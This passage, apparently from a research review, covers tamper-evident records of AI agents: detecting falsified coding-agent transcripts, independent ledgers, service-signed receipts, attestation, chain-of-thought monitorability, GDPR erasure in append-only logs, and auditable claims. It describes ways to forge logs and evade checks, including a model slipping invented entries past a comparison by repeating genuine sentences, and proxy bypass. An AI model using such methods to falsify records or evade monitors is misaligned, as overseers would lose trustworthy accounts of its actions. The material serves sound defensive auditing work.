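Dai and colleagues also tested whether a careful reader can spot a false record. They took 115 records of coding tasks in which an agent had to find and fix a fault, and removed, rewrote or invented one entry in each. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5, comparing both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Readers then saw one version at a time.

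| Reader | Named the fault correctly | Flagged altered records | Flagged clean records by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 runs | 37% | 10% |

Claude did best overall. Gemini caught more alterations, but only by also flagging two in five clean records. The human participants were volunteers the researchers knew, and professional auditors might do better.

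Omissions were especially hard to detect. The researchers showed Claude and DeepSeek the aider records that lacked a reply, mixed with honest ones, and asked whether each was faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest ones.

Both models did better with the invented claim about the tests, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. But when the researchers asked Claude only what had happened in each run, it quoted the invented claim every time as the agent's own report. An auditor who asks a model to summarise records, but not to look for falsehoods, could pass the falsehoods on.

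The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and mark which ones were supported by more than the agent's own words. Claude marked 87% as corroborated, but only 69% were. For Gemini the figures were 96% and 41%, and for DeepSeek 94% and 48%. Even the true figures are generous, because they count tool output that the harness itself had filed.

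A stronger model might catch more of the clumsy changes, but even a perfect reader couldn't tell from the record that someone had removed an entry without leaving a trace.

### Comparing two records

The study's remedy is a second writer, a party or component outside the harness that keeps its own record of the same events. The researchers placed theirs at two points that a harness can't avoid. A proxy between the harness and the model logged every request and reply. Other software monitored the agent's computer and logged every program that started and every file that changed. The combined log, which they call the ledger, is hash-chained, and a public timestamp service dates its latest hash.

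Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions:

- If something is in the ledger but not in the record, the harness left it out.
- If something is in the record but not in the ledger, the harness invented or rewrote it.

The comparison is mechanical. Each record format needs 15 to 26 lines of code to split it into messages and tool calls, plus a short list of exemptions for text that a harness is allowed to write itself. Simply giving the AI readers the ledger did not help them name the fault more often.

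| Test | Alterations caught | Clean records flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| aider altered to keep false records | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Held-out records in five formats | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm in the second row makes the method look better than it is. The software flagged 37 of the 115 clean records when it used only the exemptions the researchers had named before reading the records. Most of the 37 involved the last tool output of a run, which the harness records but never sends to the model. The researchers had exempted that output for one format and later extended the exemption to two others.

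The tests with GPT-5.5 are better evidence because the researchers set every rule before the runs. The software reported missing entries in 15 of the 84 clean records, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls. The 52 in the last row includes five omissions that the original scoring script missed because it couldn't read one harness's database properly. To check that the rules were not too lenient, the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledgers of unrelated runs, and the software flagged every one.

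They also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to slip one invented entry past the check in each of 100 records. It failed in all 65 attempts that used newly written text but succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because the check tested only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how many times. A one-line fix, made after the first 50 records, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

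### Bypass and collusion

The comparison assumes that the harness can reach the model only through the proxy. If it had another route, the ledger would miss any calls made that way. If the harness also left those calls out of its own record, the two records would agree and the software would report nothing. In the GPT-5.5 tests, the researchers closed off every other network route, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. They also prevented the harness from writing to the ledger's record of model traffic. In their earlier runs, the harness had inherited a database login that would have allowed this, although no harness used it.

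At a real company, the operator would set up this isolation and would probably run the proxy too. The study assumes an honest operator. An employee who controls both records can make them match, so a match would not show that either record is accurate.

A copy that the operator doesn't hold would expose the forgery. OpenAI keeps its own copy of calls to its models, and Dai and colleagues retrieved copies of all 708 calls in the 84 runs. Each was identical to the ledger's version, and checking the records against OpenAI's copies gave the same results. For the two harnesses they added later, OpenAI returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316.

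The ledger can be incomplete even when everyone is honest. A run's last tool output never reaches the proxy, because nobody sends it back to the model. The software that monitors the computer records whether a program reported success or failure, but not what it printed. The check also skips prompts a harness writes, so someone who knew the rules could hide an invented entry there.

The experiments used fourteen coding tasks of at most seven minutes each, with one operator. They did not cover memory that an agent carries between sessions. The method should extend to such memory, since a model writes most of the entries and the proxy would log the replies that contain them. However, the study did not test this over months of summaries and merges.

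### Who could keep the second record

At the invoice company, several outside parties and components already handle part of the evidence.

| Second writer | What it could confirm | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The prompts of 3 March and 9 June, and the model's replies | Changes that staff made by hand, and whether the payment went through |
| Tool gateway, which passes the agent's calls to other services | The payment request and the bank's response | Calls that took another route |
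| Bank | The account, the amount and the time | Why the agent chose that account |
| Mail server | The email, its sender's address and its arrival time | Whether the agent read it, and what it saved |

The model provider's copy of the agent's traffic is the most useful record for questions about memory. The copy for 3 March contains a reply with the text of the bank-details note if the agent wrote the note that day, but not if an employee typed it in May. Comparing the agent's memory with this copy would also flag every proper correction by staff, so the company would need a separate, signed record of those corrections.

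But someone has to keep the copies until a dispute arises. Dai and colleagues fetched theirs within 24 hours, while the supplier complains three months after the email. A company that runs an open model on its own machines has no outside provider to keep copies. If one firm supplies both the model and the memory service, it produces both records. That may be acceptable in a dispute between the invoice company and its supplier, but not in one about the firm's own software.

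A tool gateway is easier to install, but the operator usually controls it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes one product, Pipelock, that signs records in a separate program beside the agent. The operator deploys that program, and a version with an independent signer was only planned.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a harness that runs an agent's tool calls and signs a receipt for each with a key the model can't reach. If the model claims to have searched a mailbox and no receipt exists, the harness can tell that the model invented the search. But the operator has the key and could still sign a receipt for a search that never happened.

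### Receipts from the bank

Figuera proposes that the service on the receiving end sign the record, since it was present and the operator doesn't hold its key. In the design, called Sello, a payment would go like this:

1. The agent sends the bank a payment order with an access token. The token contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, and the token issuer's signature prevents anyone from swapping the key.
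2. The bank makes the payment or refuses it.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and response.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and submits it to a public log with witnesses.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts linked to the token, then verifies and decrypts them.

A receipt takes 467 bytes, and creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting the time to reach a public log. This overhead would not stop services from issuing receipts, but they have no reason to do so, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero.

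The design protects an owner who hires someone else to run an agent. The invoice company both owns and runs its agent, so the receipts would be encrypted for the party whose conduct is in dispute. An auditor who had the token could find the receipts in the public log and count them, but would need the company's key to read them. The bank should therefore encrypt a second copy for the auditor, or keep one that a court can order it to produce. The auditor would also need the original payment order to learn the account number, because a receipt contains only a hash of the request.

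Figuera acknowledges that the evidence could fall short in several ways. For example, an agent that calls no outside service leaves no receipts. If the accounts-payable agent's memory is on the company's own machines, most of what the agent does with it would leave none. Figuera suggests regular "heartbeat" receipts from designated services, so that a missing receipt would be noticeable, but has not specified how they would work.

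A dishonest service can sign a false receipt. If a payment normally involves several independent services, missing receipts from the others would look suspicious. But if all of the services collude with the operator, the owner can't detect the false receipt.

The log's operator can also leave out receipts, for example by returning ten valid ones when there are twenty. To guard against this, the owner could download the whole log and search it, or use several logs whose operators are unlikely to collude. The operator could also sign a statement that the list is complete, which would at least make a false answer provable if the missing receipts turned up.

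### What attested hardware adds and assumes

If no outsider can watch the agent, the company could put the recorder out of reach of its own administrators. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the operating system cannot read or change. An outsider can verify what is running there by a procedure called remote attestation:

1. The processor loads the recorder into the protected area and computes a hash of its code.
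2. The outsider sends a random number.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hash and the random number, using a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The outsider compares the hash with that of the published recorder.

This addresses the weakness Zhang concedes in PunkGo, that an administrator can rebuild its log. Zhang leaves the protected version to future work and says it would also need outside checkpoints. The checkpoints are necessary because the log itself sits on ordinary storage, where an administrator could delete it or restore an older copy.

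According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of an attestation depends on how well the manufacturer built the protected area, whether the list of expected hashes is up to date, and how far the outsider trusts the manufacturer's attestation service. Without the random number, the company could replay a report from before it changed the recorder. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) found a gap in this protection in open-source reference code that checks reports from a related kind of security chip.

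In the same paper, the hardware also signs a record of the agent's action, so one report covers both the state of the machine and a recorded outcome. Omega, the system in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), goes further and covers the agent's code, its models, the user's input and the result. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls extending attestation to the model a significant engineering challenge, because language models need a lot of memory, vary in their output and deliver it piece by piece. *AI Identity* (2026) distinguishes proof that particular code is running from proof that a particular model produced a particular output, which requires other methods.

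Attestation identifies the program but doesn't ensure that it keeps a complete record. An attested, unmodified copy of SWE-agent would drop the same tool calls as before. A recorder also captures only what passes through it, so the company could attest one agent and run a second, unrecorded, on an ordinary machine. Attested hardware is therefore most useful for protecting a second writer that the operator has to host, such as the proxy in front of the model, once an outsider has established that all traffic goes through it.

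### Accurate records of false information

The payment of 9 June could be fraudulent even if all the second writers' records of it agree, because none of those records shows that the account belonged to a thief.

Dai and colleagues built a case in which a false test result reached every record of the conversation. They altered a harness so that, when a test failed, both the model and the record received a passing result. The proxy logged the false result because the harness had sent it to the model. The separate log of programs revealed the falsification in all 11 runs where it occurred, because the test program had reported failure. It raised no alarm in 14 normal runs.

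In two of the altered runs, the fault was still there at the end. Claude Sonnet 5 judged both correctly from the harness's record alone, then changed its answer to "fixed" when it also had the ledger. A second record can make a false statement more convincing if it confirms only that someone made the statement. A record of the event itself exposed the lie. For the bank details, the equivalent would be the supplier's own confirmation.

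A record can also reproduce a source accurately but mislead investigators about what the model received. In some runs cline, another coding agent, cut long tool outputs to 8,000 characters before sending them to the model but kept the full text in its record. If the accounts-payable agent's harness did this with a long email, an investigator might find a fraud warning at the bottom and conclude that the agent had ignored it, even though the model never received it. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) compares harnesses that change the evidence in other ways, such as compressing earlier failures or leaving out evidence that would take too many resources to gather. An investigator therefore needs the exact prompt as well as the source documents.

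### Reasons that nobody wrote down

The supplier's lawyer may ask why the agent trusted an email from an unfamiliar address. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, and a harness can log it. But this text may be missing. The records of the 28 SWE-agent runs with GPT-5.5 contained tool calls and their results, but no sentences written by the model.

Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

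OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and to some changes in model design. It also found that later training can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Its measures are indirect, but OpenAI concludes that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models improve. A rule requiring operators to log all reasoning text would therefore capture less over time, and some of the logged text might not reflect the model's real reasons.

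In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) treats this as a problem of accountability and argues that people must remain able to scrutinise AI as it becomes more capable. An investigator of the June payment could still replay the step without the note to see whether the note changed the agent's choice, but the replay can't show whether the model noticed the unfamiliar address and discounted it, or never considered it.

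### Memory outside the memory store

The proposed requirement covers memory entries, but an agent can also carry information forward in places that no one has labelled as memory. For example, when a conversation grows long, aider has a model summarise it and keeps the summary for later use in the same run. In their tests, Dai and colleagues found four such summaries that aider had kept in working memory but not written to its record. Each could have influenced what the agent did next.

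An agent can also keep information in ordinary files. The accounts-payable agent might save the new bank details in a spreadsheet in its working folder and read them from there in June, without creating a memory entry. This can happen even if an operator turns the memory feature off, as it did in the experiments that Lin and colleagues cite. Another agent can also store the information. If the accounts-payable agent tells a purchasing agent about the new account in March and asks for it in June, the first agent's memory log shows nothing in between.

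Caches store copies of earlier results to save time, so they can return outdated values. Suppose staff correct the account number on 8 June, but the memory service answers a search the next day from a cache that still holds the old number. The agent would then pay the wrong account, even though the memory log shows the correct number.

In all these cases, the information has to enter the model's prompt before the model can use it. A log of complete prompts would capture the account number whether it came from a memory entry, a spreadsheet, a cache or another agent. An operator could then look for prompt content that can't be traced to a memory entry or known document. This is a good reason to base a requirement on what reaches the model rather than on what a product calls its memory. But the log has to contain the text itself. If the provider stores the conversation and the harness sends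 only a reference to it, a proxy would log the reference, and the text would have to come from the provider.

Knowledge in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, does not pass through the prompt. Suppose the company had trained its model further in April on past correspondence, including the thief's email. The model might then produce the false account number with no note in its prompt. There would be no memory entry to trace, and a gate that compares payments with labelled entries would find no match.

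The company could at least keep a hash of each version of the weights and a list of the training documents. Omega's attestation already covers the model and any add-on weights, so an outsider could confirm that the model had changed between March and June. If the company had also kept the older weights, an investigator could run both versions on the 9 June prompt and see whether only the newer one chose the thief's account.

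## Deletion and privacy in append-only memory

A log of complete prompts would help an investigator answer many questions, but it would also hold every name, phone number and private remark that reached the model. In an append-only log, all of it would stay for as long as the log exists. Data protection law, however, requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need, and it gives people a right to have their data erased.

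### The right to erasure and its exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. The supplier in the invoice case is a company, so its account number is not normally personal data. But the agent's 10 February note on payment terms would contain personal data if it also included the name and mobile number of the supplier's bookkeeper.

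Article 5 of the GDPR allows a company to process only the personal data that its purpose requires (data minimisation). The company may keep that data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires (storage limitation).

Article 17 contains the right to erasure. A company must erase someone's data without undue delay if, for example, it no longer needs them, it processed them unlawfully, or the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal basis. The right does not apply as far as the company needs the data for one of these reasons:

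| Exception | Could the invoice company use it? |
|---|---|
| Freedom of expression and information | No |
| A legal duty to process the data, or a public task | Yes, if a law requires it to keep these records |
| Public health | No |
| Archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair them | No |
| Legal claims | Yes, for data it needs in the dispute over the payment |

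If the bookkeeper changes jobs in May and asks the company to erase her number, the company should comply, because nobody has complained yet and it has no use for the number. If she asks in late June, the company can keep whatever it needs to answer the supplier's claim. That would include the entries about the bank details, and perhaps her number too if someone had called it to check the new account.

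The exception lets the company keep evidence but does not require it to. A manager who wants the March entry gone could claim to be deleting it for privacy, so an auditor needs to know that an entry was deleted and on what grounds.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted its final guidance on blockchains in July 2026. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) state that technical impossibility does not excuse a breach of the GDPR, and that a blockchain's lifetime is not automatically an acceptable retention period. A company that cannot delete an entry must be able to make it anonymous. The data left on the chain must not identify the person directly, and the company must erase any other data that someone could reasonably use to identify them.

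Part of the guidance does not cover a chain that one organisation runs for itself, as the invoice company might, though the EDPB suggests that the same safeguards could be useful there. If its log is private, the company can also start a new one every quarter and delete each old log in full when its retention period ends, which a public blockchain does not allow.

### Keeping only hashes in the log

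Another option is to keep the text in an ordinary database and put only its hash in the log. The hash chain described earlier needs a small change for this, because each of its hashes covered the text directly. Once the company deleted entry 1, an auditor could no longer recompute h₁. Hashing in two stages, as in Emirdag's records, avoids the problem:

cᵢ = H(mᵢ)

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

The log stores cᵢ and hᵢ. After the company deletes the text m₁, an auditor can still verify that the chain is unbroken and that its first entry has the fingerprint c₁. If someone else has a copy of the text, the auditor can also check that copy against c₁.

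But a bare hash may not hide what the company deleted. Suppose the entry was just the bookkeeper's ten-digit phone number. There are 10 billion possible numbers, and anyone who has c₁ can hash each of them until one matches. A machine that tests a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. Predictable text around the number, such as "Bookkeeper's mobile:", does little to prevent this.

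To prevent this, the software adds a secret random value rᵢ, often called a salt, before hashing:

cᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ mᵢ)

With a salt of 128 bits, each phone number has 2¹²⁸ possible hashes, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

| What the attacker has | Combinations to test | Time at a billion hashes a second |
|---|---|---|
| A bare hash | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds |
| A salted hash and its salt | 10¹⁰ | 10 seconds |
| A salted hash whose salt no longer exists | 3.4 × 10⁴⁸ | About 10³² years |

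The company has to keep the salt for as long as it wants to prove what the entry said, so it must keep the salt secret and destroy it along with the text. Each entry also needs its own salt. If all entries shared one, destroying it to erase the bookkeeper's entry would leave the company unable to check everyone else's.

Entries in a Merkle tree need salts too. To prove that entry 2 was in the log, the company gave A1, the hash of entry 1, to the supplier's lawyer. If entry 1 is short and was hashed without a salt, the lawyer can guess its text and check each guess against A1, even though the entry may concern somebody else.

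The EDPB accepts salted hashes as a safeguard and considers unsalted ones generally insufficient on a public blockchain. It also describes "perfectly hiding" commitments. A commitment is a value that fixes a message without revealing it, and a perfectly hiding one reveals nothing even to someone with unlimited computing power. The Pedersen commitment is a standard example:

C = aᵐ × bʳ (mod p)

Here m is the entry encoded as a number, r is a secret random number and p is a large prime. The numbers a and b are public, chosen so that nobody knows the x for which b = aˣ. For every possible entry, some value of r gives the same C, so once the company destroys m and r, C fits every phone number equally well.

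This method gives weaker protection against forgery. Anyone who worked out x could claim that C stood for a different entry, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could work out x. An operator who chooses the method for permanent privacy therefore gives up some long-term assurance that the record is genuine.

### Destroying the key

With encryption, the company can keep the entries themselves in the log:

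1. For each entry, the software generates a random key and encrypts the text with it.
2. It puts the encrypted text in the log and the key in a separate store.
3. Authorised staff fetch the key when they need to read the entry.
4. To erase the entry, the company destroys every copy of the key, including backups.

Once the company destroys the key, every copy of the encrypted text becomes unreadable, including those that outsiders hold. An auditor can still verify that the encrypted text is unaltered and see its position and approximate length. If the log instead contains only hashes, the company has to find and delete every copy of the text.

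The auditor can't verify that the company destroyed the key, because a hidden copy leaves no trace in the log. The EDPB adds that encrypted personal data are still personal data, and that even the best current encryption will eventually become obsolete if the chain lasts indefinitely. It therefore advises against putting encrypted personal data on a blockchain. It gives the same advice about hashed data, but elsewhere in the guidelines it accepts a keyed hash as proof that data existed, which could understandably confuse operators.

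If a company uses one key per person, destroying a single key erases everything about the bookkeeper. That includes entries the company may still need for someone else, since most messages concern at least two people. One key per entry avoids this, provided the company can find all the entries that concern her.

### Tombstones

Missing text looks like tampering unless there is a record explaining it. When an operator deletes an entry in MemLineage, the software adds a tombstone to the Merkle log with the entry's identifier and the reason for the deletion. The original leaf, which is a hash of the identifier and the signature, stays in place. An auditor can verify that the entry existed and that the operator declared it deleted, but not that the stated reason was true.

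For that, the auditor would need to see the bookkeeper's request. The company should store the request outside the log, because a tombstone that named her would put her back into the permanent record. The tombstone only needs a code for the legal ground for the erasure.

Ouyang and Hou call deletion in their design "deliberately not destructive" because they want to prevent anyone from quietly removing inconvenient entries. To comply with an erasure request, the company must also delete the entry's text, and it should delete the entry's nonce at the same time. The nonce is a 16-byte random value that the signature covers together with the text. Without it, nobody can test guesses about the text against the signature.

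The source hash is less safe because it is a plain SHA-256 hash of the original data. If a later note derives from a text message containing only the bookkeeper's number, that note's source hash would still reveal the number after the company deleted the message.

### Redaction receipts

Emirdag's profile for agent records removes sensitive values before they enter the log:

1. The operator's software takes a value, such as a phone number, out of the record.
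2. It adds a redaction receipt with the name of the field, a SHA-256 hash of the original value, the policy applied and the time.
3. The operator signs the redacted record and sends it to the custodian.

The custodian never holds the original value. If the company deletes its copy, an auditor can still verify the signature, the chain and the rest of the record, and can see which field the software removed and under which policy. Anyone who still has the value can show that it matches the hash.

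However, the receipt in the April 2026 draft has no field for a salt, so the custodian could recover a phone number from it in ten seconds. A salt that only the operator holds would solve this. Signed payment records can also contain raw personal information, although Emirdag states that they never do. The custodian must check that a payment record has at least one redaction receipt, but not that the receipts cover every sensitive field, so the company could redact something harmless and leave the bookkeeper's name in the summary.

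Redaction also does not help a person who asks for erasure after the record has reached the custodian. Emirdag makes the custodian responsible for erasure but forbids it to delete any record it has admitted.

If a custodian deleted a record's contents but kept its header, the hash chain would stay intact, because it uses only a hash of the contents. An auditor could no longer verify the operator's signature, which covers the contents themselves, and would have to rely on the custodian's receipt. The header would still show the agent's identifier and the time of the action. Emirdag warns that such details reveal when and how often an agent acts, which could be sensitive if the agent works for one person.

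### When a hash counts as personal data

A hash of the bookkeeper's note is personal data for the company as long as the company still has the text and the salt. Lawyers disagree about whether it is also personal data for an outside witness who has only the hash.

In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice endorsed a "relative" approach to personal data, which the EDPB followed in draft guidelines on anonymisation. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the same dataset can be personal data for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. A witness who receives only checkpoints therefore probably holds no personal data, while a custodian with bare hashes of phone numbers probably does.

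The EDPB adopted that draft on the same day as its final blockchain guidelines, which treat a salted hash as personal data without distinguishing between holders. The draft was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). In its report on the blockchain consultation, the EDPB (2026) also declined to recognise any particular cryptographic method as fully compliant.

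The European Commission has proposed writing a relative definition of personal data into the GDPR. MLex, a legal news service, reports that the Commission presents the change as codifying recent case law and that business groups welcomed it. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged member states to reject it. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* describes the proposal as making what counts as personal data effectively subjective.

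The outcome could affect how many organisations are willing to act as witnesses, because a witness that holds personal data takes on legal duties. The invoice company's duties would hardly change, because it has the text.

### Finding and deleting what the agent derived

Erasing the February note is not enough if the merged note from April repeats the bookkeeper's number. Lineage records help, as they did when Motwani removed planted items, because software can use them to find everything that drew on the February note.

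A person or a model still has to read each entry the search finds before it is deleted. A summary stating that the supplier expects payment within 30 days may derive from the bookkeeper's email without containing anything about her. If each summary draws on many entries, deleting every descendant would also destroy a lot of useful memory. The company could instead have the model rewrite the merged note from the remaining sources, then delete the old version and leave a tombstone. The company should also search all stored text for her name and number, because the lineage record may be missing a parent.

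Freeths' *The autonomous governance frontier*, a law firm's analysis, argues that removing individual facts from a vector database is hard to do without making the agent less useful. A vector database represents each text as a list of numbers so that software can search by meaning. But software can easily delete a record once it has been identified. Finding a person's details is harder after records have been merged several times, which is a good reason to keep lineage.

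The same links also form a detailed record of her contacts. They can show when she wrote, whose agent read her messages, and which decisions relied on them. The EDPB notes that metadata such as event logs and transaction identifiers can be personal data if it makes a person identifiable, so storage limits apply to this record as well as to the messages.

Removing her from the map is awkward in MemLineage. The signature on the merged note covers its list of parents, so taking the February note off the list makes the signature invalid. Leaving the February note's identifier on the list reveals when the agent wrote the deleted note, because MemLineage uses UUIDv7 identifiers, which begin with the time of creation in milliseconds. Someone with the company's mail records could compare that time with incoming messages and perhaps work out who sent the original. Purely random identifiers would prevent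 this. Without them, the company has to replace the merged note with a newly signed version that leaves the February note off its list.

### Trade secrets and legal advice

An agent's memory may also contain prices, product plans and other commercial secrets. Under EU law, information counts as a trade secret only if its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A confidentiality agreement with an auditor can be one such step, but each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak. Salted hashes reduce this risk because the company can prove to outsiders what the log contained without handing over the text.

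Legal privilege protects confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. Suppose the finance director asks the company's lawyer whether the company must pay the invoice twice, and the agent reads the answer and saves a summary. If the company gives an auditor the agent's whole memory, the supplier might argue that the company has waived privilege. The rules differ between countries, so it is safer to keep agents out of legal correspondence or give them a separate memory for it. The lineage record needs the same protection, since it could reveal that the company consulted a lawyer the day before someone changed an entry.

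A company could also misuse these protections by labelling the March note as privileged to keep it from the supplier. A judge or independent lawyer could inspect the note in private, check it against the hash from March to see whether it was the original text, and decide whether the label was justified.

### Employees and the regulators' advice on agent memory

Employees' messages and questions also pass through agents. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats activity logs as a form of memory, alongside the memory an agent uses for its work. Logs can protect people by making an agent's actions traceable, but the AEPD warns of "hyper-surveillance" when they record more about users than privacy and security require. At the invoice company, a full log would show what each clerk asked the agent and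 how often they overruled it. Managers could use this to judge the clerks' performance, even if the company kept the log to investigate fraud.

The AEPD's recommendations include the following:

- separate memory by purpose and, where appropriate, by case and user
- set strict retention periods for each category of data
- make it possible to switch off persistent memory for some tasks
- replace users' names in logs with pseudonyms
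- log only what traceability and security require

Under the guidance, operators should also design memory so that people can see, correct and erase their data. The law firm Freshfields interprets the guidance to mean that persistent memory is a significant compliance risk.

British operators have less regulatory guidance. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its "early thoughts" on agentic AI in January 2026, but the report is explicitly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*.

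The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, recommends that a component shared by several activities, such as a language model, keep no prompts or replies. The operator can record them separately for each activity. This leaves fewer places where someone could assemble a profile of an employee or customer, but it conflicts with the case for a second writer because it removes the outside check that the model provider's copy would offer.

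A salted hash could preserve much of that check. The provider would hash each prompt and reply together with a random value, send that value to the company, and keep only the hash. If the company later produced the text and the random value, the provider could confirm that the model had received and written exactly those words. If the company said it had lost the text, the hash would still show that an exchange took place.

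## What auditors can conclude from the records

An auditor who obtains the invoice company's logs, proofs and receipts still has to work out what they show. Companies make claims about their agents, such as "every action is logged" or "our agent is safe", that nobody can test until someone specifies what they cover. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains how to specify this, borrowing from assurance engagements, in which accountants check a company's statement against agreed criteria.

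### From a claim to a verdict

Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things:

- the policy, and which version of it
- the actions and the period covered
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each one
- the rule for turning those records into a verdict

The company and the auditor should agree on all four before anyone opens the records. Otherwise the company could read the logs first and then choose the period or reading of the policy that suits it. They need this agreement even where the EU AI Act requires logging, because the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

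If the claim is that every action followed a policy, the auditor can reach one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | When the auditor can give it |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | The records establish that at least one action broke the policy |
| Supported | Evidence shows that the records captured every action, and each one followed the policy |
| Undecidable | Neither condition holds, and the auditor names the missing record |

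### One claim about emails in five states of evidence

Zhao illustrates the method with a law or consulting firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. Zhao invented the records for teaching and did not run an agent.

The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Zhao rewrites this as an auditable claim: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. Under P-7, each such email needs a permission, called a grant, that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out. This claim is narrower than the firm's because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents for one recipient.

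Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server logs the grants, and a mail gateway logs deliveries.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Claim undecidable, because settings don't record any emails |
| B | All three logs agree on one email, which a person approved four seconds before delivery | This email complied, but the claim needs the others too |
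| C | The agent's chat window logged a confirmation for an email to a press address, but the server's complete log has no grant for it | Claim contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant for an email, and a storage migration destroyed the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed, hash-chained log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account | Undecidable for the fourth email |

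In state C, the agent's own interface wrote the confirmation, but P-7 requires a grant from the server. The user may still have clicked "confirm", and the verdict doesn't establish what the user understood or who is legally responsible.

In state D, the grant may have existed, so an auditor who reported a violation could be wrong. Zhao recommends reporting the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping. That seems right, and the failure should have its own consequences, because otherwise a company could avoid a finding of violation by losing the log.

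In state E, the agent may have sent the fourth email through an unlogged path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. A gateway that recorded which program sent each email could have shown which of these happened.

All three record-keepers belong to the same company. Zhao treats the server and the gateway as independent because other teams run them, which is reasonable if the suspect is the agent or the team that runs it. The supplier's lawyer suspects the whole company, so the lawyer needs records from outside it.

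### Why a verified log can't show that nothing is missing

State E is an instance of a general result, which Zhao proves by comparing two possible histories.

Suppose an auditor wants to check whether every email an agent sent had a valid grant, and the log shows two emails, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't. A sound rule, meaning one that never returns a false "supported" or "contradicted", can therefore only return "undecidable".

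Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints don't help auditors tell the two histories apart, because they cover the entries the company submitted, which are the same in both. The hash chain that Dai and colleagues added to aider failed for this reason. A gateway log does help if the third email had to pass through the gateway, because the two histories then leave different records.

Zhao assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. That is too generous, since a company could log a phone call to the supplier that nobody made. The proof holds without the assumption, because allowing inventions only adds histories that could have produced the same log. But findings that rely on the company's own entries become weaker, especially where those entries favour it.

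Zhao's proof also requires certainty, whereas financial auditors accept some risk of error. It doesn't cover sampling or how large an error must be to matter. An auditor might still reasonably believe that a careful company left nothing out, but that belief would rest on trust in the company, and the hashes wouldn't strengthen it.

Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence. An auditor needs only a complete grant log with no grant for one such email, and records showing that the agent sent that email, even if the company has lost everything else. In state C, the agent's own log showed that it had sent the email. In state E, no record showed who had sent the fourth email, so the missing grant didn't refute the claim. If the agent sent 10,000 emails, one failed check would refute the claim, but it would still be undecidable after 9,999 successful checks. An honest company will therefore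 often get "undecidable" too, unless it arranged for an independent record before anything went wrong.

Nobody has yet measured how well auditors would do with this method. Zhao proposes planting known violations in a full set of records, deleting some fields and logs, and counting the correct and incorrect verdicts.

### Logs that lack the right fields

Zhao's method extends an earlier framework for judging single actions. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which Zhao co-authored, divides this framework into five dimensions.

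| Dimension | Auditor's question | Needed for the payment of 9 June |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The account, the amount and the bank's response |
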